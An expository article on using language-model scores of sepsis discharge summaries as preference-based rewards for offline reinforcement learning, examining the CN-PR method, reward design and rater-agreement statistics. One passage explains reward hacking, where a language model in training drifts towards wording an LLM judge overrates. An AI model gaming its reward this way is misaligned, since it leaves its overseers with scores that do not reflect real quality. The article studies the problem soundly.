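# Using language models to score clinical notes as a training signal for reinforcement learning

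## Treatment learning from hospital records, and where the reward comes from

A large language model can read the account of a hospital stay and score how well the patient did. Researchers now use such scores to train other programs through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. Some of these programs recommend treatments, and others are language models that reason or write about patients. The score reflects the patient's outcome when training a treatment program and the quality of the text when training a program that writes, because both are hard to judge with a formula. A patient can do badly and still have excellent notes, so one score cannot replace the other.

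### The sepsis task

Much of the work on treatment has grown out of the problem of dosing fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, in which an uncontrolled response to infection damages the patient's organs. Blood vessels widen and blood pressure falls. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. The 2020 review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* explains that doctors give intravenous fluids to restore blood volume and vasopressors to counteract the widening. How much of each to give is an open question. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, also from 2020, says doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. They give fluid until it brings no further improvement, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, then start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock.

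*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) turned this problem into a reinforcement-learning task, and later studies have kept most of its set-up. The study divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Suppose that at one step a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 58, very little urine, and a raised lactate, which is a sign that the tissues are short of oxygen. Those readings and some forty others make up the *state*. The *action* is what the doctors gave over the four hours. The study sorted fluid volumes and vasopressor doses into five levels each, from none to the top quartile, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. The recorded sequence of states and actions is the patient's *trajectory*. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state to an action,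 such as giving a certain amount of fluid and vasopressor at a particular blood pressure and lactate level.

The *reward* is the number the learning algorithm tries to maximise. In the 2018 study it was +100 at the end of the trajectory if the patient was alive 90 days later, −100 if not, and zero at every step before that. The sum of rewards along a trajectory is the *return*,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

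where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A factor near 1 favours long-term results such as survival, and a factor near 0 favours quick physiological improvement, as Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, explain to clinicians. Sepsis studies commonly use 0.99. Over the 18 steps of a full 72-hour record, a final reward of 100 is then still worth about 84 at the first step. Most of the algorithms estimate, for each state and action, the return that would follow, and then pick the action with the highest estimate.

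In a video game, the program could improve those estimates by trying different actions, but it can't be allowed to experiment with vasopressor doses on patients in shock. Clinical researchers therefore use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the policy is learned entirely from past records. These records show only what happened under the doses doctors chose. Where doctors almost never gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the estimate for that dose is close to a guess, and an algorithm that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick doses whose estimates are too high. The 2018 study therefore discarded any transition that appeared fewer than five times in its data.

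Evaluating the finished policy is difficult for the same reason. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the doctors' records to estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy, often by giving more weight to trajectories in which the doctors acted as the policy would. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, tested such estimates on policies that no one would want to use. One of them chose doses at random, in the proportions the doctors had used overall, without regard to the patient. Under one common estimator it scored −3.78, better than the doctors' −4.39 and level with the best learned policy's −3.79. Such a high score for a policy that ignores the patient suggests that the estimator is flawed. Claims that a learned policy would have saved lives may be wrong for the same reason.

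### Survival as the reward

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a yes-or-no reward for survival is simpler than one built from physiology and harder to get wrong. Researchers still use this kind of reward. In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), each trajectory earns a single reward at the end, +1 for survival or −1 for death. However, an algorithm can learn little from this reward.

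Death is fairly rare. Of the 17,083 Boston admissions in the 2018 study, 11.3% ended in death in hospital, and 18.9% of the patients had died by day 90, so about four in five earned the same reward. The reward also comes late, as a single number after as many as 18 dosing decisions, and the algorithm has to determine which of them mattered, a difficulty researchers call credit assignment. Luo adds that much of what determines survival, such as other illnesses, infections or an operation, lies outside the two treatments, fluids and vasopressors. An algorithm that can adjust only those two may credit them with outcomes they barely affected.

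Researchers must also choose when to stop counting deaths. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) stop at discharge from intensive care. They argue that penalising the policy for a death sixty days later might teach the algorithm that stabilising a patient and sending them home was a mistake.

Survival is also a coarse measure. Survivors of critical illness face a real risk of readmission and a shorter life expectancy, and *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) notes that they are not all in the same condition when they leave. A patient who walks out after four days earns the same +100 as one who goes to a nursing facility on dialysis. Deaths differ too. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, object to labels that equate dying with failure. They argue that sepsis is the natural end of life for some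 frail patients, and that treating every case in historical data as reversible biases a model towards escalating treatment. Komorowski's 2018 study had already encountered part of this problem. It excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer choosing doses to help the patient survive.

### Rewards built by hand

The usual remedy is to add smaller rewards at every step. Many designs start from SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades, so that a higher total means a sicker patient. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from SOFA on the ground that the score is easy to interpret and suits a sequence of decisions better than a final outcome alone. A common version brings in lactate. In Luo's form, the reward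 at each step is

$$-0.125 \times (\text{change in SOFA}) \;-\; 2 \times \tanh(\text{change in lactate})$$

with a further −0.025 if SOFA is above zero and has not moved, and ±15 at the end for survival or death. (The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.)

If a patient's SOFA score rises by 2 points and their lactate by 1 mmol/L, the SOFA change lowers the reward by 0.25 and the lactate change lowers it by 1.52. SOFA would have to rise by about 12 points, half the scale, to lower the reward as much as that rise in lactate. Xu and colleagues describe the weights in rewards of this type as largely ad hoc, though some clinicians might defend this weighting. The formula also varies between studies. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares its CN-PR method, which learns a reward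 from discharge summaries, with a SOFA-lactate reward whose first term depends on how many organ systems score above zero.

The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which combines routine vital signs into one measure of risk, gives a simpler reward. Luo rescales it to run from 0 to 1, subtracts it at every step, and subtracts a further 1 if the patient dies. Its appeal is that there are no weights between components to choose, but the reward still implicitly weights death against the running penalty. Death can account for at most 1 point of the doctors' return of −4.39 in Luo's test data. The rest is the running penalty, which grows with the length of the record. Without discounting, a patient who dies after three steps at 0.9 has a return of −3.7, which is better than the −5.4 for a patient who survives 18 steps at a steady 0.3.

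Murray and colleagues raise a related worry about OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Its reward included −20 for death and +1 for a reduction in the dose of norepinephrine, another vasopressor, so enough small rewards could outweigh the penalty for a death. Other researchers have rewarded a fall in the predicted risk of dying, but according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, that prediction depends on how doctors treated the patients in the data.

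The choice of reward changes which method looks best. Luo compared the same algorithms under three rewards. Deep Q-networks won most often with NEWS2, and conservative Q-learning won most often with survival alone. With the SOFA reward, every reinforcement-learning method won less often than a network that imitated the doctors.

Researchers can also infer the reward instead of writing it. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal doctors seem to have had from what they did. It assumes that they acted close to optimally, which Tan and colleagues note is often false in practice. Preference learning doesn't need this assumption and uses people's judgments of which of two trajectories went better. These judgments take many hours of clinicians' time. To save that time, a language model can read the notes and make the judgments instead.

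### What a discharge summary adds

Most of these notes come from MIMIC-IV, a database from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 intensive care stays from 2008 to 2022. Its tables hold vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders and doses, fluids in and out, procedures and billing codes, as well as a date of death for patients who died within a year of their last discharge. The notes are in a companion release, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, with three underscores in place of each name or other identifier, and about 2.3 million radiology reports. It has no daily progress notes or nursing notes, which partly explains why researchers who want an account of a patient's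 stay use the discharge summary.

A discharge summary is a document that one of the treating doctors, often a junior one, usually writes around the day a patient leaves hospital, for whoever will look after the patient next. It covers why the patient came in, what happened, how they responded to treatment and their condition on leaving. A table can show creatinine, a marker of kidney function, rising on the second day, and the summary may add that the team attributed the rise to a drug, stopped it, and saw the kidneys recover. Tan and colleagues kept the sections with this sort of interpretation, such as the hospital course and the discharge condition, and cut the pasted-in laboratory tables and imaging reports.

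The writer of the summary already knows how the stay ended, and may describe the same first day of treatment differently depending on whether the patient recovered or died. The summary also covers the entire stay, which can include weeks on an ordinary ward after the last decision about vasopressors.

### Two uses of a language model's score

An *LLM label* is a score or category that a language model assigns to a text and that researchers then use as data. In treatment learning, as in CN-PR, the model reads the summary of a completed stay and labels the patient's course, and that label supplies the reward for the doses in the record. In the other use, the policy is itself a language model. The state is a prompt, such as a patient's chart with a question about it, and the action is the model's reply. A second model, the *LLM judge*, grades the reply, often against a *rubric*, a list of weighted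 criteria, and the grade is the reward.

A treatment policy learns from a fixed set of labels. If the labels are wrong, it will learn the wrong lesson, and it can exploit errors in a reward function fitted to them, but it cannot write new summaries to earn higher scores. A language model in training, by contrast, keeps writing new texts and gets a grade for each, so it can drift towards whatever wording the judge overrates. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

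### Agreement, reliability and validity

Researchers usually compare LLM labels with clinicians' ratings of the same texts before training on the labels. They report the comparison using different statistics, and the choice of statistic can determine whether the result looks good.

*Exact agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. If two doctors score ten summaries from 1 to 5 and match on seven, it is 70%. Some of those matches would happen by luck, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

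$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned scores at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose two doctors each call 90 of 100 summaries good and 10 poor, and agree on 90 of them (85 good, 5 poor). By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is only 0.44.

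*Gwet's coefficient* has the same form but a different estimate of chance agreement, which shrinks when nearly everything falls into a single category. With two categories, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items in one of them. For the same hundred summaries, the estimate is 0.18 and the coefficient is 0.88. Both figures are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about guessing, and the gap between them is widest when ratings are lopsided, as they tend to be when most patients do well.

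Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally, whether the two scores are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. Suppose a doctor scores five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while one colleague gives them 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and a second gives them 1, 2, 3, 4, 1. Plain kappa between the doctor and either colleague is 0.75. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.94 for the first colleague and 0.20 for the second.

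*Spearman correlation* compares only the order in which raters place the items. If one rater scores four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4, 5, the correlation is 1, although the raters never give the same score. That may be enough for a method that only needs to know which of two patients did better. The *intraclass correlation* measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. Its absolute-agreement form gives 0.77 for the same scores because one rater is always a point higher, while its consistency form ignores a constant shift and gives 1. The same small disagreements between raters produce a lower intraclass correlation when the patients all fared much alike, because less of the variation comes from real differences.

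All of these statistics measure *reliability*, which is whether raters agree. Raters can agree perfectly on a score that lacks *validity*, meaning that it doesn't measure what it should. For example, a model and three clinicians might all give top marks to patients who arrived with a mild infection and went home within days, but the score may mostly reflect how ill the patients were on arrival, which no dose of fluid could have changed. Researchers test validity by checking labels against another measurement, called the *reference standard*, and the right standard depends on the question. Expert consensus is good enough for testing whether a model reads a summary the way clinicians read it. It is a much weaker standard for whether the treatment was good, because experts who see only the summary depend as much as the model does on what its author chose to write down.

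## From discharge summary to reward: the CN-PR method for sepsis

Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), which Tan and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the hand-built sepsis reward with one learned from discharge summaries. A language model first uses each patient's summary to give the hospital course a *trajectory quality score* (TQS) from 1 to 5. A small neural network then learns a reward for every four-hour step, so that stays with higher scores have higher total rewards. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm uses those rewards to learn a dosing policy.

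### The patients and their notes

The patients come from MIMIC-IV and met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Tan and colleagues took the last intensive care stay of each hospital admission if it lasted between 12 hours and 21 days and the discharge summary followed within 14 days of the patient leaving intensive care. This gave them 30,594 hospital stays, and 25,370 remained after further checks on the measurements needed to build a trajectory. Of these, 3,877 (15%) ended in death. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such filters may favour well-documented patients with better outcomes.

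Each trajectory runs from at most 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after it. The state has 48 variables, and the actions are the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels. The lowest nonzero fluid level covers volumes up to about 50 mL in four hours, and the highest covers volumes over 520 mL.

The researchers kept each summary's history of the present illness, hospital course, and discharge diagnosis, condition, destination and instructions. They cut the laboratory tables and imaging reports, which kept the input short. They also added a short header above the text with the patient's baseline SOFA score, the length of the intensive care stay, and whether the patient was on dialysis at the start of intensive care and at discharge. The dialysis entries let the model distinguish a patient whose kidneys failed during the stay from one who had needed dialysis for years.

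### The scoring prompt

The scorer is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Tan and colleagues gave it instructions but no worked examples. They set its temperature to 0 so that it always chose the most likely next word or word fragment. That should make the scores repeatable, and 92.2% matched exactly when scoring was repeated.

The model is instructed to act as an expert intensivist reviewing outcomes and to judge how well treatment went, with special attention to fluids, vasopressors, antibiotics, organ support and source control (removing or draining the site of infection). The policy will control only fluids and vasopressors, so if a surgeon drains an abscess a day late and the patient does badly, the low score still counts against the fluid and vasopressor doses.

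| TQS | Definition | Typical features in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline, with little sign of stabilising | Sudden collapse, often in the first 24 to 48 hours |
| 2 | Died after a prolonged or largely irreversible course | Very poor health beforehand, several failing organs on arrival, or shock that resisted treatment |
| 3 | Survived with a poor outcome | New and lasting need for dialysis or a ventilator, catastrophic neurological damage, or a move to hospice care |
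| 4 | Survived with partial recovery | Organ failure under control, but considerable illness or disability remains |
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery | Timely, effective treatment of sepsis and little lasting organ damage |

Further instructions cover borderline cases. New dialysis that continues at discharge is strong evidence for a 3. Long-standing dialysis should not lower the score by itself, and dialysis that stopped before discharge counts as partial recovery. A move to a nursing facility is not enough for a 3. The model should use SOFA and length of stay only as context.

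If the summary is empty, corrupted or too sparse to show what happened, the model must not guess. It reports 0 for both the score and the second number, which weights the case in training. On its own, a score of 0 would rank the patient below everyone who died. The zero weight prevents this because comparisons with that patient then have no effect on training.

The model writes the score and the weight on one line and a justification of at most 40 words on the next. The justification may name only one dominant factor, and the instructions forbid hedging, so a clinician who checks these justifications will find the same confident tone in clear and doubtful cases.

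In the paper's example, a man arrived with low blood pressure and low blood sugar and needed norepinephrine for a short time. Doctors in the coronary care unit soon weaned him off it, found disease in several coronary arteries and placed two stents. He went home with a further coronary procedure planned. The model gave him a 4, with a weight of 0.82. Its justification cited the quick weaning and the successful stenting, and listed chronic heart failure as the remaining limitation. Heart failure therefore seems to have kept him from getting a 5, and no choice of fluids or vasopressors over those few days could have cured it.

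### Relevance and confidence

The 0.82 is the *task relevance score*, a number from 0 to 1 for how much information the summary contains about the treatment decision the policy has to learn. It should be high when the summary describes shock, fluids and vasopressors and connects them to the outcome, and low when the summary is mostly about another illness.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Sequential Treatment Decision-Making* (Tan, See and Feng, 2026), the first version of the paper, called this number a confidence signal. Relevance and confidence can differ. Suppose a patient comes in with a broken hip, has a mild infection that clears in a day, and walks out a week later. The model can be almost certain of a 5, even though the summary contains almost nothing about vasopressors. Another patient spends four days in septic shock, and her summary records each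 change of treatment. That makes the summary highly relevant, but her score is uncertain because she leaves so weak that a reader could argue for a 3 or a 4.

The first version conflated the two ideas. Its main text defined the number as relevance to sepsis management, but in the prompt the researchers asked how clearly the patient's course supported the score and reserved values of 0.90 and above for well-described courses with a single evident driver of the outcome. A number produced that way would give the hip patient nearly full weight.

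In that version the cardiac patient's number was 0.92, which makes sense as a measure of clarity. Even 0.82 seems high for relevance to sepsis, because the published excerpt mentions low blood pressure and norepinephrine but no infection, antibiotics or fluids. Neither number measures how often the score is wrong, which researchers can learn only by checking scores against expert labels.

### Value judgements in the scale

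Any scale from 1 to 5 has to rank outcomes that people value differently. Tan and colleagues rank an abrupt death below a prolonged, expected one. This makes some sense for judging treatment, because an early collapse in a patient who might have lived reflects worse on the care than the death of someone with metastatic cancer and failing organs. But they tell the model to consider how abrupt the death was, not whether anyone could have prevented it. A patient who dies within hours of an unforeseeable bleed may therefore get a 1, while a patient who declines for three weeks after late antibiotics before dying may get a 2.

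Some patients might also prefer a quick death to a slow one. In *Understanding the Meaning of a Good Death*, an interview study of people with Parkinson's disease, participants feared a long decline, and one called dying stuck in bed "a dirty trick", though they were not facing septic shock.

The scale also places every survivor above every patient who died. A score of 3 can mean permanent dependence on a ventilator or catastrophic brain damage. Huttmann, Magnet and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of life and life satisfaction are severely impaired*, reported very poor quality of life among people who went home on invasive ventilation after failed weaning. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* cites several studies in which people, including physicians, considered a persistent vegetative state worse than death, though it cautions against reading such answers as a wish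 to be allowed to die. The ranking is defensible, but a policy trained on it will favour survival in a vegetative state over death, even for patients who would have refused to be kept alive that way.

Patients receiving the same comfort care can get different scores depending on where they die. A patient who moves to a hospice and dies there two days later gets a 3, while one who dies on the ward gets at most a 2. To evaluate their policies, Tan and colleagues use a separate discharge scale from 0 to 7, on which hospice discharge and death in hospital both score 0.

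### Learning a reward from comparisons

Tan and colleagues use the scores to decide which of two stays went better, then look for a per-step reward that would explain all those comparisons. Using the score directly as a reward at the end of each trajectory, like the ±100 for survival, would have left the same credit-assignment problem.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could work with large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. A network learned a reward whose sum over a clip predicted their choices, while the agent trained to maximise that reward. In some tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score. The contractors needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

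*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed that a fixed set of recordings, ranked from worst to best, can be enough to learn a reward, without the agent producing new clips for people to judge. The method, T-REX, learns a reward that gives higher-ranked recordings a larger total. Unlike the reward in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, this one has to account for why some attempts were better than others, so a policy trained on it can surpass all of them. In simulated robotics and Atari games, the policy often did more than twice as well as the best recording.

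The method appeals to clinical researchers because hospital records also contain a mixture of better and worse treatment. But a sepsis policy can't be trained in a simulator, as the T-REX policies were. *TROFI* (2025) adapts T-REX to offline learning by fitting the reward to a ranked subset of trajectories and then using it to label every state in the dataset. CN-PR has the same structure, but a language model supplies the ranking. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) makes a similar substitution in robotics, using a vision-language model to compare the attempts of a simulated robot arm.

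Scoring each stay separately puts all 25,370 in order without asking a language model to compare about 322 million possible pairs, which would be far too many. The drawback is that patients with equal scores form no pair. Christiano and colleagues kept ties, treating them as an even split between the two clips, because a tie also carries information. Most of the sepsis patients scored 4 or 5, so CN-PR discards a very large number of comparisons, including all those between two patients with good recoveries.

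To get from an order to a reward, Tan and colleagues use the *Bradley-Terry model*. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is *i*'s share of their combined strength. In CN-PR the items are trajectories, written τ, and the strength is the exponential of the return:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_i)}{\exp R(\tau_i) + \exp R(\tau_j)}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$$

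Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward that the network gives for the patient's state and the doctors' action at step *t*. The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 50% if they are equal and about 82% if the better stay's return is higher by 1.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win a game.

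### One pair, worked through

Training adjusts the network to make a *loss* as small as possible. For a pair in which stay *i* has the higher score, the CN-PR loss is

$$w_{ij} \, \log\!\big(1 + \exp(m_{ij} - (R_i - R_j))\big)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the gap between the two scores, multiplied by both relevance scores. The margin $m_{ij}$, which is how far apart the returns should be, equals a constant plus a second constant times the score gap.

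Take a patient with a score of 5 and a relevance of 0.9, and another with a score of 2 and a relevance of 0.8. The score gap is 3, so the weight is 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. Assume that the margin for this gap is 2.0 and that the network currently puts the better stay ahead by 1.5. The loss is then

$$2.16 \times \log(1 + e^{\,2.0 - 1.5}) = 2.16 \times 0.974 \approx 2.10$$

The two stays are already in the right order, but the gap between them is smaller than the margin. Without a margin, the loss would be about 0.44, and training would push the two stays apart much less strongly. If the order were reversed, with the worse stay ahead by 1.5, the loss would be about 7.6.

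The score gap affects both the weight and the margin, and the step from 2 to 3 counts the same as the step from 4 to 5, even though it separates death from survival. If relevance is equal, a pair of survivors scored 5 and 3 gets twice the weight of a pair in which one patient survived with a 3 and the other died with a 2.

Stroke researchers face the same difficulty with the modified Rankin Scale, which grades disability. *Weights for ordinal analyses of the modified Rankin Scale in stroke trials* points out that conventional analyses value each change of grade equally, although quality-of-life data suggest larger steps among the worse grades. Critical care researchers sometimes avoid the problem by comparing patients on outcomes in a fixed order of priority. *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* describes a pairwise method that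 compares patients first on death, and on time on the ventilator only if death does not settle the comparison. CN-PR also ranks survivors above patients who died, but the strength of its training signal does not follow that priority.

Large gaps also magnify gross errors. If the model misreads a death as a full recovery, every comparison between that patient and another who died has a score gap of 3 or 4. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that any answer was random. CN-PR makes no such allowance. A low relevance score shrinks the effect of an error, but a summary can be highly relevant and still get the wrong score.

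### How the total becomes a reward for each step

The language model evaluates a whole stay, but the network must produce a reward for each four-hour step. Because the return is a plain sum of these rewards, the loss pushes equally on each one. In the worked pair, it pushes the reward up at every step of the better stay and down at every step of the worse stay, always with the same strength, about 1.34 per unit of reward. The pair alone therefore doesn't show which doses helped.

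Rewards differ between steps only because the same network assigns rewards for all patients. It learns to give high rewards to combinations of readings and doses that occur mostly in high-scoring stays, and low rewards to those that occur mostly before deaths. Its inputs are the patient's readings and a short list of learned numbers for each fluid and vasopressor level, so it can give different rewards to different doses in the same state. But the readings alone can also account for much of the ranking, since patients with very high lactate tend to do badly on any dose.

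*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the general concern that a reward trained to compare trajectories may do so well and still lead to a poor policy when it is used to choose actions. In sepsis, a network could rank most stays correctly by how sick the patients were but provide little information about which of two doses is better.

Record length is a further complication. Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on equal-length pieces of their recordings, but CN-PR adds up the rewards over whole records, which can range from a few steps to 18, without dividing by the number of steps. Patients who died spent a median of 97 hours in intensive care, compared with 58 for survivors, so their records are probably longer on average. A network could then reduce its loss by giving every step a slightly negative reward, whatever the dose. The running NEWS2 penalty has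 a similar weakness.

Tan and colleagues add a penalty on the square of each reward, which keeps the rewards from growing without limit. After training, they cut off the lowest and highest 1% of rewards and squeeze the rest into the range from −1 to 1:

$$r^{\text{final}} = \tanh(r / k)$$

where *k* is a scaling constant. This keeps extreme values from destabilising the policy's training. It preserves the order of individual rewards, as Tan and colleagues note, but it can change the order of their sums. Suppose that *k* is 1 and that one patient's two steps have rewards of 3 and 0, while another's have 1 and 1. The first patient is ahead by 3 to 2 before the squeeze and behind by about 1.0 to 1.5 after it. Two stays can therefore swap places after the network has learned to rank them correctly. How often that happens depends on *k* and on how unevenly the rewards are spread over the steps.

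### From reward to policy

With a reward attached to every step, the records become ordinary material for offline reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues train a deep Q-network to estimate the return for each of the 25 actions. For every recorded step, training moves the estimate for the doctors' action towards

$$r + \gamma \, Q'\big(s', \; \arg\max_{a} Q(s', a)\big)$$

which is the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. With a reward of 0.3, a next-state value of 4.0 and the discount factor of 0.99 that they use, the target is 4.26.

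The formula uses two networks, $Q$ and $Q'$, one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. This *double* version reduces the tendency to pick actions whose value is overestimated. The network is also *dueling*, which means it separates the value of the patient's condition from the additional value of each dose.

Neither device is enough for doses that doctors almost never gave. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for all actions and raises the estimate for the one in the record. The policy then recommends an unusual dose only if it looks much better than the usual one. This protects patients against guesses and keeps the policy close to what doctors already do.

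Tan and colleagues trained policies on the survival, SOFA-lactate and NEWS2 rewards with the same algorithm and settings. In their tests, agreement with the CN-PR policy tracked recovery more closely than agreement with the other policies did. It tracked mortality about as well as agreement with the best of the other policies.

The finished policy needs no notes. The language model reads summaries only to produce the training labels. The reward network uses readings and doses, and the policy uses readings alone. A hospital could therefore compute a recommendation at the bedside from the vital signs and laboratory results it already records, before anyone writes a summary. Tan and colleagues could also apply a version of the reward to patients in an Amsterdam database without scoring their notes.

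### Three days of doses and a whole hospital stay

The summary covers the entire admission, but the trajectory covers at most 72 hours. Of the patients who died, more than half had been in intensive care for longer than that, and a quarter for nearly eight days or more. The rules for choosing patients also allow up to two weeks between intensive care and the discharge summary. If a patient was in intensive care twice during the admission, the summary describes both stays, but the trajectory comes only from the second.

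Suppose a patient's shock resolves by the second day, but she develops pneumonia on the tenth and eventually leaves the hospital dependent on a ventilator. She scores 3. When she is compared with a patient who scored 4 or 5, training lowers the rewards for her first three days, even though her treatment on those days may have been excellent. The relevance score does little to prevent this, because a summary that describes her shock and vasopressors in detail will count as highly relevant.

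Scoring the whole stay still has an advantage, because too much fluid on the first day can keep a patient on a ventilator a week later, and a score that stopped at 72 hours would miss that harm. Late events that have nothing to do with early treatment add noise, which should partly average out over thousands of patients. Late events are a more serious problem when they share a cause with early doses. For example, doctors may give less fluid to a patient with a weak heart, who is also more likely to deteriorate on the ward. Unless the 48 variables capture that weakness well enough, the network will learn that small fluid volumes lead to poor outcomes.

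Tan and colleagues ask the model to focus on intensive care decisions where possible, but the summary may not separate these from other decisions. A more direct remedy would be to work out when each event happened and score only the relevant days. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (Noroozizadeh and Weiss, 2026) uses language models to extract findings from published case reports and place them in time, because these reports are among the most complete records of an illness but are dated after it ended. In the medR experiments, Xu and colleagues instead use a language model to help reward each treatment step. Tan and colleagues suggest learning from notes written during the stay, which would require a source other than MIMIC-IV-Note.

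## Does the CN-PR score measure good treatment?

Tan and colleagues have good evidence that their language model reads discharge summaries much as clinicians do. They also show that the reward learned from its scores is higher for patients who recover well, although the way they built the scale guarantees part of that result. It is harder to show that the score measures good treatment, and their evidence for this is weak. That evidence comes from comparing the policy's recommendations with the doses doctors gave, and nobody has yet treated a patient by following the policy.

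### Agreement with clinicians

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. Weighted kappa was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 between the clinicians themselves, and exact agreement was 72% and 74% respectively. With 150 summaries, the 72% could be off by about seven points in either direction by chance, so the model's agreement with the clinicians is hard to distinguish from their agreement with each other. The first version of the paper had a weaker test, in which one clinician reviewed 50 cases and judged the model's reasoning coherent, because it is easier to accept a plausible justification than to arrive at the same score independently.

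A weighted kappa above 0.9 looks close to perfect, but this scale makes high values fairly easy to reach. Take a cohort in which 15% of patients died, half of them with a score of 1 and half with a 2, while 10% of the survivors score 3, 45% score 4 and 45% score 5. Suppose two raters always agree on who died, which almost any summary makes plain, and otherwise hand out scores at random in those proportions. They give the same score to only 43% of patients. Quadratic-weighted kappa is

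$$1 - \frac{\text{mean squared disagreement}}{\text{mean squared disagreement expected by chance}}$$

which here comes to 1 − 0.80/2.87, or about 0.72. Plain kappa for the same two raters is 0.17. The weighted version is so much higher because the largest possible disagreements are between a death and a survival, and these raters never have one.

The real raters did much better than that. In the same invented cohort, raters who matched on 72% of patients and were one point apart on the rest would reach about 0.90. The observed 0.910 suggests that nearly all the disagreements were by a single point. Plain kappa would be about 0.59, which is respectable but leaves real doubt about whether a given survivor is a 4 or a 5. Tan and colleagues set a minimum score gap for the pairs they train on. If the minimum is two points, confusing a 4 with a 5 does less harm, but the reward is then trained only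 indirectly to distinguish partial from good recovery.

The distinction between scores of 1 and 2 is the most open to dispute on the scale, and the review provides little evidence about it. If the 150 patients died at the same rate as the whole cohort, only about 23 of them could have scored 1 or 2.

Agreement on the task relevance score was lower. Weighted kappa was 0.661 between the model and the clinicians and 0.684 between clinicians, with exact agreement of 49% and 52%. The model again agreed with clinicians about as closely as they agreed with each other, but clinicians often disagree about how much a summary reveals about sepsis treatment. Training multiplies the two patients' relevance scores, so these differences compound. If one reader gives both patients 0.9 and another gives both 0.7, the products are 0.81 and 0.49.

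Randomness in the model explains little of the disagreement, since its repeated scores agreed with its first ones at a weighted kappa of 0.965. A bigger limitation is that the clinicians read the same summaries as the model and would also miss anything the summaries left out, so the review mostly tests reliability. Tan and colleagues reasonably describe it as supporting the scores' clinical consistency, and they acknowledge that the scores may reflect biases in how doctors document care.

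Even a perfect measure of a patient's outcome would be a noisy measure of treatment because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a robust patient may survive poor decisions and a very sick one may die despite the best care. A more direct test would be to show clinicians the full chart up to each dosing decision, hide the outcome to avoid hindsight bias, and ask whether the dose was reasonable.

### Correlation with outcomes

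On patients held out from training, the learned reward's average per step had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the TQS. Because so many patients share a score, a continuous reward could reach at most about 0.94 with the invented spread of scores above. The network therefore recovers the order of the scores only in part, but it separates the extremes well. The average rewards of patients who scored 1 and patients who scored 5 were 3.4 standard deviations apart.

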